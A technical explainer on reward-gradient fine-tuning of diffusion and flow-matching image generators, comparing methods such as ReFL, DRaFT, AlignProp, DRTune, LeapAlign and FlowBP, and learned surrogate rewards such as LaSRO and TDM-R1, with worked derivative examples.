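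ReFL avoids both obstacles because it trains only one random late step. From the noisy latent at that time, t, it jumps straight to an estimate of the clean image:

x̂₀ = xₜ − t · v(xₜ)

The reward model scores x̂₀, whose derivative with respect to the weights is −t · ∂v(xₜ)/∂θ. Backpropagation therefore stores activations from only one run of the network and doesn't multiply Jacobians across sampling steps.

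However, the reward model scores an estimate that the sampler would have refined further, and an estimate made too early is blurry. Xu and colleagues tracked ImageReward's scores for these estimates over 40 steps. Every estimate scored low up to step 15. Between steps 15 and 30, some good images began to score higher, but the scores generally separated good images from bad ones only after step 30. ReFL therefore picks its step from the last ten.

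Xu and colleagues reported that training on the last step alone was very unstable and gave bad results. Clark and colleagues found the opposite with their method, DRaFT (direct reward fine-tuning). Basic DRaFT backpropagates through all 50 steps, using LoRA and checkpointing. DRaFT-K detaches the latent when K steps remain, so the gradient passes through only those K steps. The table gives the average HPSv2 score after training on HPSv2 for 10,000 updates. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.270 before training.

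| Method | Steps that carry the gradient | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | 50 | 0.303 |
| DRaFT-30 | 30 | 0.312 |
| DRaFT-10 | 10 | 0.343 |
| DRaFT-5 | 5 | 0.350 |
| DRaFT-1 | 1 | 0.347 |
| ReFL | 1 | 0.343 |

DRaFT-1 slightly outperformed ReFL and showed no sign of instability, so training on the last step does not always fail. The reason for the disagreement is unclear, because the two groups used different reward models and training settings, and Clark and colleagues clipped their gradients throughout.

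The full gradient gave the worst result in the table. Every run had the same number of updates, so the shorter chains' lower computing time does not explain their better scores. Clark and colleagues attribute the result to gradients exploding as K grows, which makes optimisation difficult.

A gradient from the last step can improve the whole image, even though that step only removes a little remaining noise, because every step uses the same weights. Clark and colleagues tested this by sampling with the original weights and switching on the trained LoRA for only the last M steps. The images changed substantially only when M was at least 10 to 20. What the network learned at the end of sampling therefore carried over to earlier steps, although the gradient does not guarantee that the change is the best one for them.

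DRaFT-LV, the low-variance version, gets more out of the last step. After the sampler finishes an image, the method adds fresh noise to it at the level of the last step, runs that step again and scores the result. With n such copies, the update is the sum

∂R(x₀)/∂θ + ∂R(x₀⁽¹⁾)/∂θ + … + ∂R(x₀⁽ⁿ⁾)/∂θ

where x₀⁽¹⁾ to x₀⁽ⁿ⁾ are the cleaned copies. With n = 2, training was about twice as efficient as DRaFT-1 for about 10% more computation, and the final HPSv2 score rose to 0.354. On the LAION aesthetic score, Clark and colleagues' methods were also over 200 times faster than DDPO, which does not use the reward's gradient.

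To save compute, Clark and colleagues also tried computing the reward's gradient once, for the original image, and reusing it for the noisy copies. Training became unstable and the generator learned little. They suspect that the gradient differs for each copy, even though the copies look almost the same. If so, exactly where a method evaluates the gradient matters a great deal.

The reward model in DRaFT always scores the finished image. For DRaFT-1 and DRaFT-LV, the finished image is the same as the estimated clean image, because the last step of a deterministic sampler outputs that estimate. Little noise remains by then, so the estimate is sharp.

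### Reaching the early steps: AlignProp and DRTune

Early steps settle the layout of an image, and neither ReFL nor DRaFT-1 trains them directly. In experiments by Prabhudesai and colleagues, backpropagating through every step made the generator produce the same image for every prompt within two passes through the training prompts. Their method, AlignProp, therefore draws a new K between 0 and 50 for each update and backpropagates from the reward model's score of the finished image through the last K steps.

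In the two-step example, a K of 1 gives −0.45 and a K of 2 gives −0.90. Varying K lets early steps contribute to some updates without requiring backpropagation through the whole chain every time. But the last step contributes to almost every update, and the first to only about one in 50. AlignProp does not weight the rare contributions more heavily to compensate, so its average update still favours the late steps.

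Prabhudesai and colleagues attributed the collapse to over-optimisation, while Clark and colleagues attributed the poor results of long chains to exploding gradients. The two explanations are compatible, since a very large update could also push a generator towards one high-scoring image. DRTune, the method of Wu and colleagues, provides some evidence on the second. It detaches the input to the network at every step:

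xₛ = xₜ − h · v(stop(xₜ))

Here stop(xₜ) has the same value as xₜ but a derivative of zero. The gradient can still pass from xₛ to xₜ through the first term on the right, where nothing multiplies it by a Jacobian. (In the older diffusion samplers that Wu and colleagues used, a known number multiplies it instead.) Each step then contributes independently, and the derivative is a plain sum over the steps chosen for training:

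∂x₀/∂θ = −Σ hᵢ · ∂v(xᵢ)/∂θ

This is the −0.95 from the two-step example. Because the steps are independent, DRTune can train a few equally spaced ones and skip the backward pass for the rest. Training about a tenth of the steps worked well. Like ReFL, the published algorithm stops sampling early, at a random point near the end, and jumps to an estimate of the finished image, which is generally what the reward model scores. The last step before the jump has a larger weight in the sum, to cover the remaining distance.

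Wu and colleagues found that the gradient grew rapidly once the chain reached about 15 trained steps, unless they detached the inputs. Full DRaFT, which had failed to learn in their setup, began to learn with detached inputs, and AlignProp needed roughly half as many updates to reach a similar reward. This supports the view that exploding gradients, rather than the early steps themselves, were holding those methods back.

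The clearest evidence for training early steps comes from a reward for mirror symmetry, which measures the difference between an image and its mirror image, so lower is better. After two hours on the same four graphics processors, DRTune had reduced the difference to 0.06, while variants of ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp were all between 0.73 and 0.78. On HPSv2.1, a later version of HPSv2, DRTune scored only slightly higher than the best version of ReFL (40.6 against 39.4). Symmetry depends on layout, whereas a preference score can rise through colour and detail, which late steps control.

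AlignProp also trains the early steps, but it had the worst result on all seven rewards in the comparison. The fixed time limit probably accounts for part of this, because AlignProp was also the slowest method per update. A method has to train the early steps with little compute and a stable gradient.

### LeapAlign: two long steps in place of many

DRTune gets its stability by dropping every cross-step term. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LeapAlign*, keep one of them. Their method first generates an image in 25 ordinary steps, without storing activations. It then picks two random times, k and the later j, and replaces the path between them and the end with two leaps:

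x̂ⱼ = xₖ − (k − j) · v(xₖ)

x̂₀ = xⱼ − j · v(xⱼ)

Only these two runs of the network need stored activations, wherever k and j fall, so any step can take part in training.

A leap does not land exactly where the ordinary steps did. Suppose the sampler in the earlier example takes four steps of 0.25. After two steps it has reached 0.9025, but a single leap over the same distance lands on 0.9000. LeapAlign adds the missing 0.0025 as a constant:

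xⱼ = x̂ⱼ + stop(xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)

The value is now the one that the sampler really reached, while the derivative is that of the leap. The same correction at the end turns x̂₀ into the finished image x₀, so the reward model scores the finished image. The derivative is

∂x₀/∂θ = −j · ∂v(xⱼ)/∂θ − (k − j) · ∂v(xₖ)/∂θ + α · j(k − j) · ∂v(xⱼ)/∂x · ∂v(xₖ)/∂θ

The last part is the cross-step term, which contains a single Jacobian no matter how many steps the sampler took. The factor α, between 0 and 1, reduces the term's size. In the two-step example, α = 0.3 gives −0.50 − 0.45 + 0.3 · 0.05 = −0.935.

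Liang and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev, an openly available flow-matching model with 12 billion parameters, on HPSv2.1. The best value of α they tried was 0.3, which gave a final score of 0.409. Without the cross-step term the score was 0.406, and the full term made training harder because the gradients were large. DRTune reached only 0.388, so most of LeapAlign's advantage over it does not come from the cross-step term. One likely source is the reward model's input, since LeapAlign did better when the reward model scored the finished image rather than the estimate x̂₀. Three leaps used more memory than two and brought no improvement.

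LeapAlign also gives less weight to images for which the leaps are inaccurate. It measures the average difference between the leap and the sampler at each of the two landing points, then divides the loss by the sum of the two differences, counting any difference below 0.1 as 0.1. An image whose leaps match the sampler exactly gets a weight of 5, and one with differences of 0.3 and 0.7 gets a weight of 1.

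To test whether training early steps improves layout, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned on prompts in the style of GenEval. The share of images with correct object positions rose from 19.5% to 30.3% with LeapAlign, 26.8% with ReFL and 24.0% with DRaFT-LV. Restricting k and j to the later half of sampling lowered the overall GenEval score. But LeapAlign's advantage may depend on the training prompts. When another group fine-tuned the same model on general prompts, DRaFT-LV scored 68.3 on GenEval and LeapAlign scored 67.4.

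### FlowBP: four choices behind every method

That group, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, treats all of these methods as versions of one procedure, which they call FlowBP. The sampler generates an image normally and saves the latents and velocities. A second, shortened backward path then carries the gradient. (The paper calls this path a surrogate, but it has nothing to do with a surrogate reward.) Designing the path involves four choices:

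- which image the reward model scores, the finished one or an estimate
- which steps carry the gradient
- how much weight each of those steps gets
- whether the path keeps a cross-step term, and how strongly.

The table compares the methods on three of these choices and shows what each method would compute in the two-step example. For the example, we assume that ReFL stops before the second step, that methods that train several steps use both steps, and that α = 0.3.

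| Method | Reward model scores | Steps that carry the gradient | Cross-step terms | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | Estimate | One random late step | None | −0.45 |
| DRaFT | Finished image | All | All | −0.90 |
| DRaFT-1, DRaFT-LV | Finished image | The last | None | −0.45 |
| AlignProp | Finished image | The last K, with K random | All within those K | −0.45 or −0.90 |
| DRTune | Estimate | A few, equally spaced | None | −0.95 |
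| LeapAlign | Finished image | Two at random | One, reduced by α | −0.935 |
| FlowBP-Sparse | Finished image | A few, mostly late | None | −0.95 |
| FlowBP-Bridge | Finished image | A few, mostly late | Across one split, reduced by α | −0.935 |
| FlowBP-Lagrange | Finished image | Several within two leaps | Across one split, reduced by α | −0.935 |

FlowBP-Sparse replays every ordinary step from the saved velocities. For a few chosen steps, it runs the network again on the saved latent and lets the gradient through. The replayed path ends exactly at the finished image, so it needs no correction, and its derivative is the same plain sum as DRTune's:

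∂x₀/∂θ = −Σ hᵢ · ∂v(xᵢ)/∂θ

Wang and colleagues used this replay to isolate the effect of the reward model's input. In ReFL and DRTune, they kept the same weights and the same trained steps, which carry the gradient, but had the reward model score the finished image instead of an estimate. On FLUX.1-dev, HPSv2.1 scores rose modestly, from 0.393 to 0.399 for ReFL and from 0.392 to 0.400 for DRTune. Both methods also improved on all four scores not used in training.

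FlowBP-Sparse picks three or four of 25 steps, and favours late ones more than the formula suggests. With the setting for FLUX.1-dev, each draw has only about a 3% chance of landing among the first 12 steps. The good results of FlowBP-Sparse are therefore weak evidence that training early steps helps, and they fit DRaFT's finding that training the last few steps can produce most of the improvement in a preference score.

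FlowBP-Bridge replays the same steps but splits the path at a time j, and lets some of the gradient cross the split:

∂x₀/∂θ = −Σ hᵢ · ∂v(xᵢ)/∂θ + α · hⱼ · ∂v(xⱼ)/∂x · Σ′ hᵢ · ∂v(xᵢ)/∂θ

The first sum covers all the trained steps, and Σ′ covers only those before the split. The cross-step term again has one Jacobian, but it is multiplied by hⱼ, the size of one ordinary step, rather than by the length of a whole leap as in LeapAlign. A moderate α gave the highest reward on FLUX.1-dev. The best α ranged from 0.1 on FLUX.1-dev to 1.0 on FLUX.2-Klein-base, so a developer would probably have to tune it for each generator.

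FlowBP-Lagrange keeps LeapAlign's two leaps and makes them more accurate. LeapAlign assumes that the velocity at the start of a leap holds until the end. FlowBP-Lagrange takes the velocities at several points along the leap, fits a polynomial through them and integrates it, much as Simpson's rule estimates the area under a curve. The derivative has the same form as LeapAlign's, with a weighted sum of velocity derivatives for each leap:

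∂x₀/∂θ = −Σ ρᵢwᵢ · ∂v(xᵢ)/∂θ + α · wⱼ · ∂v(xⱼ)/∂x · Σ′ ρᵢwᵢ · ∂v(xᵢ)/∂θ

The weights wᵢ come from the integration. The factor ρᵢ is 1 at the start of each leap and 0.25 at the added points, which keeps the added points from inflating the gradient. With one velocity per leap, the method reduces to LeapAlign.

The leap's accuracy matters because of the correction at the end of LeapAlign's path. The reward model computes its gradient at the finished image, x₀, but that gradient is multiplied by the derivative of the leap's estimate, x̂₀. The product is a reasonable approximation if the two images are close, but if they are far apart, the update combines the reward gradient for one image with the generator's derivative for another. Clark and colleagues tried to reuse a gradient between noisy copies and failed, which suggests that even small differences can matter.

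Wang and colleagues tracked the distance between x₀ and x̂₀ during LeapAlign training. At one point the distance became very large, and the reward collapsed during the same period. This failure differs from over-optimisation, in which the optimised reward keeps rising. The distance stayed smaller with FlowBP-Lagrange.

The timing fits the explanation but does not prove it. An inaccurate gradient can damage the generator, but a damaged generator may also follow more sharply curved paths, which long leaps approximate badly. The collapse is also not inevitable, since LeapAlign reached an HPSv2.1 score of 0.406 on FLUX.1-dev in the same paper's main comparison, the best among the earlier methods. The distance takes almost no computation to measure during training, so a developer using long leaps can monitor it alongside the reward.

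## How does a learned surrogate replace a metric that has no gradient?

Backpropagation requires a differentiable score. LaSRO (latent-space surrogate reward optimisation), which Jia and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025, provides a differentiable substitute for metrics that have no gradient. It first trains a network to rank latents in the same order as the metric ranks the decoded images, then uses that network's gradient to fine-tune a two-step generator.

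### Why policy gradients struggle with two steps

Policy-gradient methods have little variation to learn from in a two-step generator, because the second pass is deterministic and only the noise between the passes varies. Jia and colleagues found that images for a given prompt and starting noise become much less diverse as the number of steps falls. Sampling during training therefore rarely produces an image much better than the ones the generator already makes.

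The map from the noisy image to the finished one is also very uneven. To measure this, Jia and colleagues took the noisy latent z that enters the second pass and mixed in a little fresh noise, with a weight of 0.01, to get a close neighbour z′. They ran the second pass on both and compared the scores s and s′ of the two finished images:

unevenness = E[ |s − s′| / ‖z − z′‖ ]

They averaged over 1,000 combinations of prompt and starting noise. The score was either ImageReward or the error that SDXL's autoencoder makes when it encodes and then decodes the image. With both scores, the ratio grew as the noise level of z rose from 20 to 500 on a scale of 1,000. The second pass of a two-step generator starts at about 500, whereas a 50-step sampler covers the same distance in many small steps.

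Jia and colleagues argue that this unevenness makes policy gradients noisy and training unstable. Their ratio supports the argument only indirectly, because it measures how steep the map is but not how often the slope changes direction. If the map were only steep, every difference in reward would grow by the same factor, and the useful signal would grow along with the noise. The gradients become noisy when the slope also changes direction over distances shorter than the random nudges, because the reward for one nudge is then a poor guide to the reward for the next.

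Another approach, reward-weighted regression, needs no policy gradient. It trains the generator to reproduce images with the ordinary denoising loss, giving high-scoring images more weight. This loss makes images blurry when the denoising steps are long. Luo and colleagues got blurry images when they combined a few-step generator directly with a standard reinforcement learning loss, so they also train a surrogate.

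A surrogate provides an exact derivative at each sampled image, including for the second pass, so training no longer has to estimate the slope from random perturbations. It does not make the generator's map any smoother.

### Stage one: learning to rank latents

The main test generator is a latent consistency model that Jia and colleagues distilled from SSD-1B, a compressed version of SDXL. It makes a 1,024 by 1,024 image in about 0.15 seconds on an A100 graphics processor. If f is one pass of the generator, c the prompt and Z the noise added between the passes, the two latents are

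z₁ = f(starting noise, c)

z₂ = f(z₁ + Z, c)

Each training step of the surrogate then works as follows:

1. Draw a prompt and run the generator N times, with new starting noise and a new Z each time.
2. Decode all the latents, both z₁ and z₂, and score the images with the target metric.
3. Find the best and worst of the N first-pass latents, and the best and worst of the N second-pass latents.
4. Update the surrogate R to lower the Bradley-Terry loss on both pairs.

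The loss is the sum

L(ψ) = −log σ( R(best z₁) − R(worst z₁) ) − log σ( R(best z₂) − R(worst z₂) )

Second-pass images are usually sharper, so a surrogate trained on mixed pairs could lower its loss just by detecting sharpness. Ranking second-pass images separately from the others prevents this. The winner and loser also start from different noise, so they can be quite different pictures.

Choosing the best and worst of several images matters most for coarse metrics. Suppose the metric is a single yes-or-no question and 80% of images pass. Two random images get different answers only 32% of the time, but a group of six contains at least one pass and one failure 74% of the time. Jia and colleagues use groups of six (N = 6) for their two coarser metrics.

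The paper reports N = 1 for ImageReward, which cannot work as described. With one image in the group, the best and worst images are the same, so R's two scores cancel. Each term of the loss is then log 2 regardless of the weights, and its gradient is zero. The surrogate clearly did learn, so training must have compared at least two images per prompt. N = 1 may mean one pair, but the paper doesn't explain it. Two images would be enough for ImageReward because its continuous scores almost never tie.

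R consists of the encoder half of Segmind-Vega's denoising network, followed by a few convolutions and a linear layer that outputs one number. Segmind-Vega is a smaller generator distilled from SDXL, so its network already takes the right kind of latent as input. Training updates all of R's weights.

The prompts came from DiffusionDB and another open collection. Jia and colleagues removed duplicates and near-duplicates, which left 873,000 prompts, and set aside 30,000 of these for testing. Training the ImageReward surrogate took 30,000 steps, or about 12 hours on eight H100 GPUs. The surrogates for the other two metrics started from this one and needed only 2,000 and 10,000 further steps. This saves time, but both surrogates therefore began as models of general preference, and the experiments do not show how much of that preference remained.

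### Stage two: following the surrogate's gradient

Stage two trains the generator to raise R(z₁) and R(z₂). Before using the scores, LaSRO puts them on a standard scale:

S[R(z, c)] = min( (R(z, c) − m) / q, 1 )

Here m is a running average of the surrogate's scores, and q is the running 90th percentile of R − m. First-pass and second-pass latents each have their own m and q. If m = 2.0 and q = 0.5, scores of 1.8, 2.3 and 2.7 become −0.4, 0.6 and 1.4, and the limit reduces 1.4 to 1.

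Dividing by q removes the arbitrary scale of a reward learned from ranked pairs. If every score doubled, m and q would double too, and S would stay the same. Above the upper limit, S is constant and its derivative is zero, so roughly the top-scoring tenth of images contribute nothing to the reward gradient. The surrogate's scores can still rise during training, because m rises as the generator improves and the limit rises with it.

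The limit has a weakness that Jia and colleagues do not discuss. The Bradley-Terry loss allows R's scores to be offset by a different constant for each prompt. With 843,000 training prompts, each appears too rarely for its own running average, so m and q must be computed over all prompts together. Poor images for a prompt with a high constant can then score above the limit, and they would contribute no reward gradient.

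The full loss adds an anchor, L_LCM, which is the loss that Jia and colleagues had used to distil the generator. The paper prints the total as

L(θ) = 500 · L_LCM + 0.5 · S[R(z₁, c)] + 1.0 · S[R(z₂, c)]

and then subtracts its gradient from the weights. Taken literally, this would lower the rewards. Limiting S from above makes sense only if training is meant to raise it, so the intended loss is

L(θ) = 500 · L_LCM − 0.5 · S[R(z₁, c)] − 1.0 · S[R(z₂, c)]

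L_LCM penalises the generator when two neighbouring points on the same denoising path lead to different finished images. Jia and colleagues compute it on the 700,000 SDXL images they had used for distillation. This keeps the generator working as a fast sampler while the reward changes the images it produces. The weight of 500 is a poor guide to the balance between the terms, because L_LCM and the rewards are on different scales.

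The algorithm does not specify whether the gradient of R(z₂) stops at the second pass or continues through z₁ into the first. Continuing it would keep the cross-step term. Both options fit in memory.

Stage two also retrains the surrogate on freshly scored images. It updates the surrogate once per generator update for ImageReward, and 20 or 50 times after every 10 generator updates for the other two metrics. Fine-tuning on ImageReward took about 48 hours on the same eight processors, bringing the total for both stages to about 480 processor-hours.

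### The link to value-based reinforcement learning

Jia and colleagues explain LaSRO's performance partly by its similarity to value-based reinforcement learning. Methods of this kind learn a function Q(s, a), which estimates how much reward will follow if a program takes action a in state s. A common way to train it is to minimise

E[ ( Q(s, a) − (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)) )² ]

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of future rewards. In LaSRO, an action produces a latent, and R plays the role of Q. Jia and colleagues set γ to 0, because they want good images after one pass as well as after two. The loss then becomes

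E[ (R(z₁, c) − r(z₁, c))² ] + E[ (R(z₂, c) − r(z₂, c))² ]

where r(z, c) is the target metric's score for the decoded latent. This is ordinary regression on the metric's values, which LaSRO replaces with a ranking loss.

With γ = 0, the analogy loses its most distinctive part, the credit a value function normally gives an early action for its later results. R scores a first-pass latent only as an image in its own right, even if the second pass would make it much better or worse.

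LaSRO more closely resembles actor-critic methods, in which one network (the critic) learns to score actions and another (the actor) learns to choose them. LaSRO's generator follows the gradient of its surrogate much as some actors follow the gradient of their critic. A critic can learn from any scored image, including one made by an older version of the generator, whereas a policy gradient needs samples from the current generator or a correction for using older ones.

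### Three target metrics

Treating ImageReward as a black box let Jia and colleagues test LaSRO on a familiar measure of general image quality.

The attribute-binding metric measures whether each object in the image has the properties that the prompt gives it. BLIP-VQA, a vision-language model, answers yes or no to two questions about each noun phrase: whether the object is there and whether it has the right attribute. The score is the share of yes answers. If the prompt asks for blue flowers and red leaves but the leaves are green, three of the four answers should be yes, so the score should be 0.75. T2I-CompBench, the benchmark that inspired this metric, instead averages the model's numerical scores for "yes". Converting those scores to yes or no makes the result easier to interpret but removes the gradient.

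The text alignment score uses BERTScore to measure how similar the prompt is to a caption of the image written by Florence-2, another vision-language model. Black and colleagues used a reward that worked the same way, and it led their generator to write animal counts into its pictures. A surrogate trained on this metric could learn the same weakness.

The table gives average ImageReward scores on MJHQ-30K, a set of prompts that differ from the training prompts and are balanced across ten common categories. RLCM is a version of DDPO for latent consistency models. PSO trains the generator directly on winning and losing images. GORS-LCM generates six images per prompt, keeps the best, and trains on it with the distillation loss.

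| Generator and training | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| SSD-1B latent consistency model | 0.609 | 0.781 |
| … with RLCM | – | 0.830 |
| … with PSO | – | 0.821 |
| … with GORS-LCM | – | 0.836 |
| … with LaSRO | 0.946 | 0.998 |
| SDXL-Turbo (512 by 512 pixels) | 0.817 | 0.839 |
| … with LaSRO | 0.904 | 0.957 |

LaSRO's gain with two steps was about four times that of the best baseline. After fine-tuning, one step also gave a higher ImageReward score than two steps had before, so a user could halve the number of passes.

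SDXL-Turbo is a fast generator distilled by a different method from latent consistency models. Its distillation loss requires a network that its developers did not release, so Jia and colleagues trained it without that loss and cut the learning rate by a factor of 300. SDXL-Turbo still improved, which suggests that LaSRO does not depend on latent consistency models.

The comparison with the baselines is reasonably careful. Jia and colleagues gave every method the same kind of anchor and tuned the learning rates. For each fine-tuned version of their own generator, they reported the checkpoint with the lowest FID (Fréchet inception distance), which measures how much the statistics of the generated images differ from those of a reference set. This makes it harder for a method to win by raising ImageReward while visibly degrading the images. But LaSRO had an extra 12 hours of surrogate training,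 and Jia and colleagues adapted the baselines themselves.

LaSRO also outperformed GORS-LCM on attribute binding and text alignment. The other two baselines were unstable on both and did worse than GORS-LCM. The text alignment scores all fell between roughly 0.545 and 0.56, so LaSRO's improvement on that metric was small in absolute terms.

### Which design choices mattered?

Jia and colleagues tested variants of LaSRO with ImageReward as the target, again on the MJHQ-30K prompts. The full method gave the best results.

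Replacing the surrogate's diffusion backbone with either a CLIP or a BLIP network of similar size, trained to read SDXL latents, lowered ImageReward scores. But CLIP and BLIP had learned from pixels, so they had to adapt to an unfamiliar input. The result supports using diffusion backbones to score latents, as does *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization*, but it provides little evidence about which network would judge finished pictures best.

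LaSRO trains the generator on the latents that two-step sampling produces, and it did better than another variant that used randomly noised images instead. That variant follows many reward-gradient methods for fast generators, which take a training image, add a random amount of noise, remove it in one pass and score the result. With the distillation settings used here, the noise level can take 100 values, but two-step sampling uses only two of them. The variant also adds noise to an existing SDXL image, whereas the second pass in real sampling works from the generator's own rough first-pass output.

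Removing the reward for z₁, the first image, also hurt two-step results, even though users of the two-step version never see it. A better first image probably leaves less for the second step to correct. LaSRO also outperformed versions that kept the surrogate fixed or used ImageReward's true gradient.

### Does the surrogate agree with its target?

As evidence that the surrogate works, Jia and colleagues report that the target metric rose after fine-tuning. They don't report how often the surrogate ranks unseen images in the same order as the metric. The increase matters more to a developer, because a surrogate that agrees with the metric on a test set is useless if following its gradient doesn't improve the images.

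The increase in average ImageReward from 0.781 to 0.998 is less informative about the surrogate gap. The surrogate's gradient, together with retraining, raised the average score, but this does not show whether the surrogate orders 65% or 95% of pairs correctly, or on which prompts it goes wrong. The weaker results with CLIP and BLIP could come from less accurate rankings, or from equally accurate rankings with less useful gradients.

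The missing figure would take almost no extra work to collect. During fine-tuning, LaSRO already decodes images and scores them with the target metric to retrain the surrogate. Comparing the surrogate's ranking of those images with the metric's before each update would give a running measure of the gap between them.

### Alternatives at four steps, and surrogates for video

Methods without a surrogate have improved since LaSRO. In *FewStepRL*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on text accuracy, using only the metric's values. Their few-step form of Flow-GRPO raised accuracy from 49.8% to 77.6% in 200 iterations, each with 1,152 images. Another method, MeanFlowNFT, reached about 94.5% after 150 iterations.

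MeanFlowNFT adds noise to finished images and trains the generator towards the high-scoring ones and away from the low-scoring ones. It therefore needs no step probabilities, so the deterministic last pass is no longer a problem. Avoiding step probabilities cannot fully explain MeanFlowNFT's result, because MeanFlowAWM also avoids them and reached only 80.2% after 200 iterations.

A few-step generator outputs the average velocity over a long interval, while most reinforcement learning losses are designed for the velocity at a single moment. In a separate test on a mix of three preference and prompt-matching scores, Lin and colleagues applied the loss behind MeanFlowNFT without correcting for this difference, and the combined score fell slightly, from 1.450 to 1.440. With the correction, it rose to 1.509. Some earlier failures may therefore have come from using these losses unchanged.

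As MeanFlowNFT raised text accuracy to 85%, the generator's average HPSv3 score fell from 12.86 to 10.64. Lin and colleagues did not test a learned surrogate, and four steps leave more room for variation than two, so their results do not settle which approach is better for the fastest generators.

Video provides another reason to learn a surrogate in latent space. VideoAlign, one of the video rewards Lin and colleagues used, is a neural network, but its software reads finished video files from disk, which cuts the gradient. HPSv3, another of their rewards, does provide a gradient, but passing it back through the video decoder took so much memory that they could use only 21 of the 81 frames in each clip. ReFL, which relied on this gradient, lowered the total reward slightly, from 16.54 to 16.46, while the best method that used only reward values reached 17.93.

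*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a latent reward model that can imitate any metric and be used to fine-tune video generators without backpropagating through the decoder. As in LaSRO, developers can train the reward model first and then alternate between updating it and updating the generator. They can also keep it fixed throughout fine-tuning.

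## Does the surrogate have to be retrained as the generator changes?

A surrogate first learns to rank images from the generator as it was before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then moves the generator towards images that the surrogate scores highly, including kinds of image that were not in the surrogate's training data. The surrogate may rank these new images inaccurately even if it ranks the old ones well.

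Suppose each image is a single number u, and the target metric is u(4 − u), which peaks at u = 2. The original generator makes only images between 0 and 1, where the surrogate R = 3u ranks every pair correctly. But the surrogate's gradient is positive everywhere, so fine-tuning moves the generator past the peak. At u = 4, the surrogate's score is 12 and the metric's is 0. If developers scored new images around u = 3 with the metric, 2.5 would score higher than 3.5, and retraining on such pairs would reverse the surrogate's gradient.

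Online adaptation retrains the surrogate as the generator changes. Three groups have compared a retrained surrogate with a frozen one, and each time the best retrained version did better. But one of the groups found that a simpler form of retraining did worse than not retraining at all.

### A loop of scoring and retraining

Online adaptation repeats four steps:

1. Generate images with the current generator.
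2. Score them with the target metric.
3. Update the surrogate on the new scores.
4. Update the generator with the surrogate's gradient.

Only the second step uses the target metric, and scoring each image takes one query. In their tutorial, Uehara and colleagues stress that the metric's scores train only the surrogate, never the generator directly. The generator can therefore go through many updates between batches of queries.

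Jia and colleagues run this loop in the second of LaSRO's two stages. The ratio of surrogate updates to generator updates is 1 for ImageReward, 2 for attribute binding and 5 for text alignment. For the last two metrics, the surrogate updates come in blocks, after every 10 generator updates. While the generator trains, LaSRO stores the best and worst latents for each prompt in a buffer, then trains the surrogate on these pairs and empties the buffer. If both kinds of update use the same batch size, the ratio is also roughly the number of times the surrogate trains on each pair.

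The paper does not explain why the schedules differ. In the first stage, text alignment also needed five times as many surrogate training steps as attribute binding, so its ranking may be harder to learn.

Each correction to the surrogate is small, because its learning rate in the second stage is 3 × 10⁻⁸, about 330 times lower than in the first stage and 100 times lower than the generator's. Yet when Jia and colleagues froze the surrogate in this stage, the two-step generator reached a lower ImageReward score on the MJHQ-30K prompts. The frozen surrogate had also learned from the two-step generator's own images, so the two versions differed only in whether the surrogate continued to learn.

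Retraining the surrogate during fine-tuning probably used far fewer queries than the initial training. LaSRO needs a winner and a loser from each of the two passes, so it makes at least four queries per prompt. Even with one prompt per step, the 30,000 steps of initial surrogate training for ImageReward took at least 120,000 queries. Fine-tuning for 5,000 generator updates, the longest run that Jia and colleagues plot, took at least 20,000 more.

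The two coarser metrics need 12 scored images per prompt. For attribute binding, a prompt with two noun phrases requires four questions per image, or 48 for all 12 images.

### TDM-R1: a surrogate made from two diffusion models

TDM-R1, which Luo and colleagues published in March 2026, retrains its surrogate in every iteration. It starts from a four-step generator that they had distilled from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using trajectory distribution matching (TDM). This generator's path from noise to image is deterministic.

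The form of the surrogate comes from the formula for the ideal fine-tuned generator, p* = q · exp(r/β) / Z. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, c) = β · log( p*(x | c) / q(x | c) ) + β · log Z(c)

So a reward can be written as the log-ratio of two generators. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for fine-tuning on preference pairs without a separate reward model, rests on the same identity. Luo and colleagues use it to build a surrogate from a diffusion model with weights ψ and a reference model:

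R(x, c) = β · log( p(x | c; ψ) / p_ref(x | c) ) + β · log Z(c)

A diffusion model does not directly give the probability of an image, but it does give the probability of each denoising step. TDM-R1 therefore adds noise to x and compares how well the two models undo it. For a step from xₜ to xₛ, the log-ratio is

( ‖xₛ − μ_ref‖² − ‖xₛ − μ_ψ‖² ) / 2η²

where μ_ref and μ_ψ are the two models' predictions of xₛ, and η is the amount of random noise in the step. An image scores highly if the trained model predicts it better than the reference does. If the squared errors are 0.10 for the trained model and 0.12 for the reference, the step adds to the score, and if they are the other way round, it subtracts from it. The same comparison works for a latent that is still noisy, so the surrogate can score every stage of sampling.

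### Learning from weighted groups

For each prompt, the generator makes 24 images and the target metric scores them. TDM-R1 standardises each score within its group, as Flow-GRPO does, to get an advantage Aᵢ.

Images with a positive advantage form the winning group, and the others form the losing group. Each group's score is the sum of R over its images, weighted by the size of their advantages, and the Bradley-Terry loss compares the two groups. Because the winners' weights are A and the losers' are −A, the loss simplifies to

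L(ψ) = −log σ( Σ Aᵢ · R(xᵢ, c) )

The advantages add up to zero, so the unknown constant log Z(c) cancels.

Suppose four images have text accuracies of 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.2. Their advantages are 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73, so the bad image has as much weight as the three good ones together. An ordinary pair would record only that a good image beat the bad one. The weights also reflect the size of a win, but only relative to the rest of the group. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the absolute scale, so accuracies of 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6 produce the same advantages as 0.90, 0.89, 0.89 and 0.88.

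### A reward for every step

The metric scores only finished images, but the surrogate also has to learn about the noisy latents at earlier steps. Luo and colleagues define the reward of a noisy latent as the average reward of the finished images it could lead to:

r(xₜ, c) = E[ r(x₀, c) | xₜ ]

A deterministic sampler turns each latent into exactly one image, so that image's score is the exact value of this average, and one query labels all the latents on the path. With a random sampler, the score of a single finished image is only a noisy estimate. When Luo and colleagues switched to random sampling, training was slower and the final result was worse.

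LaSRO, by contrast, needs a second query because it scores the first-pass latent as an image in its own right.

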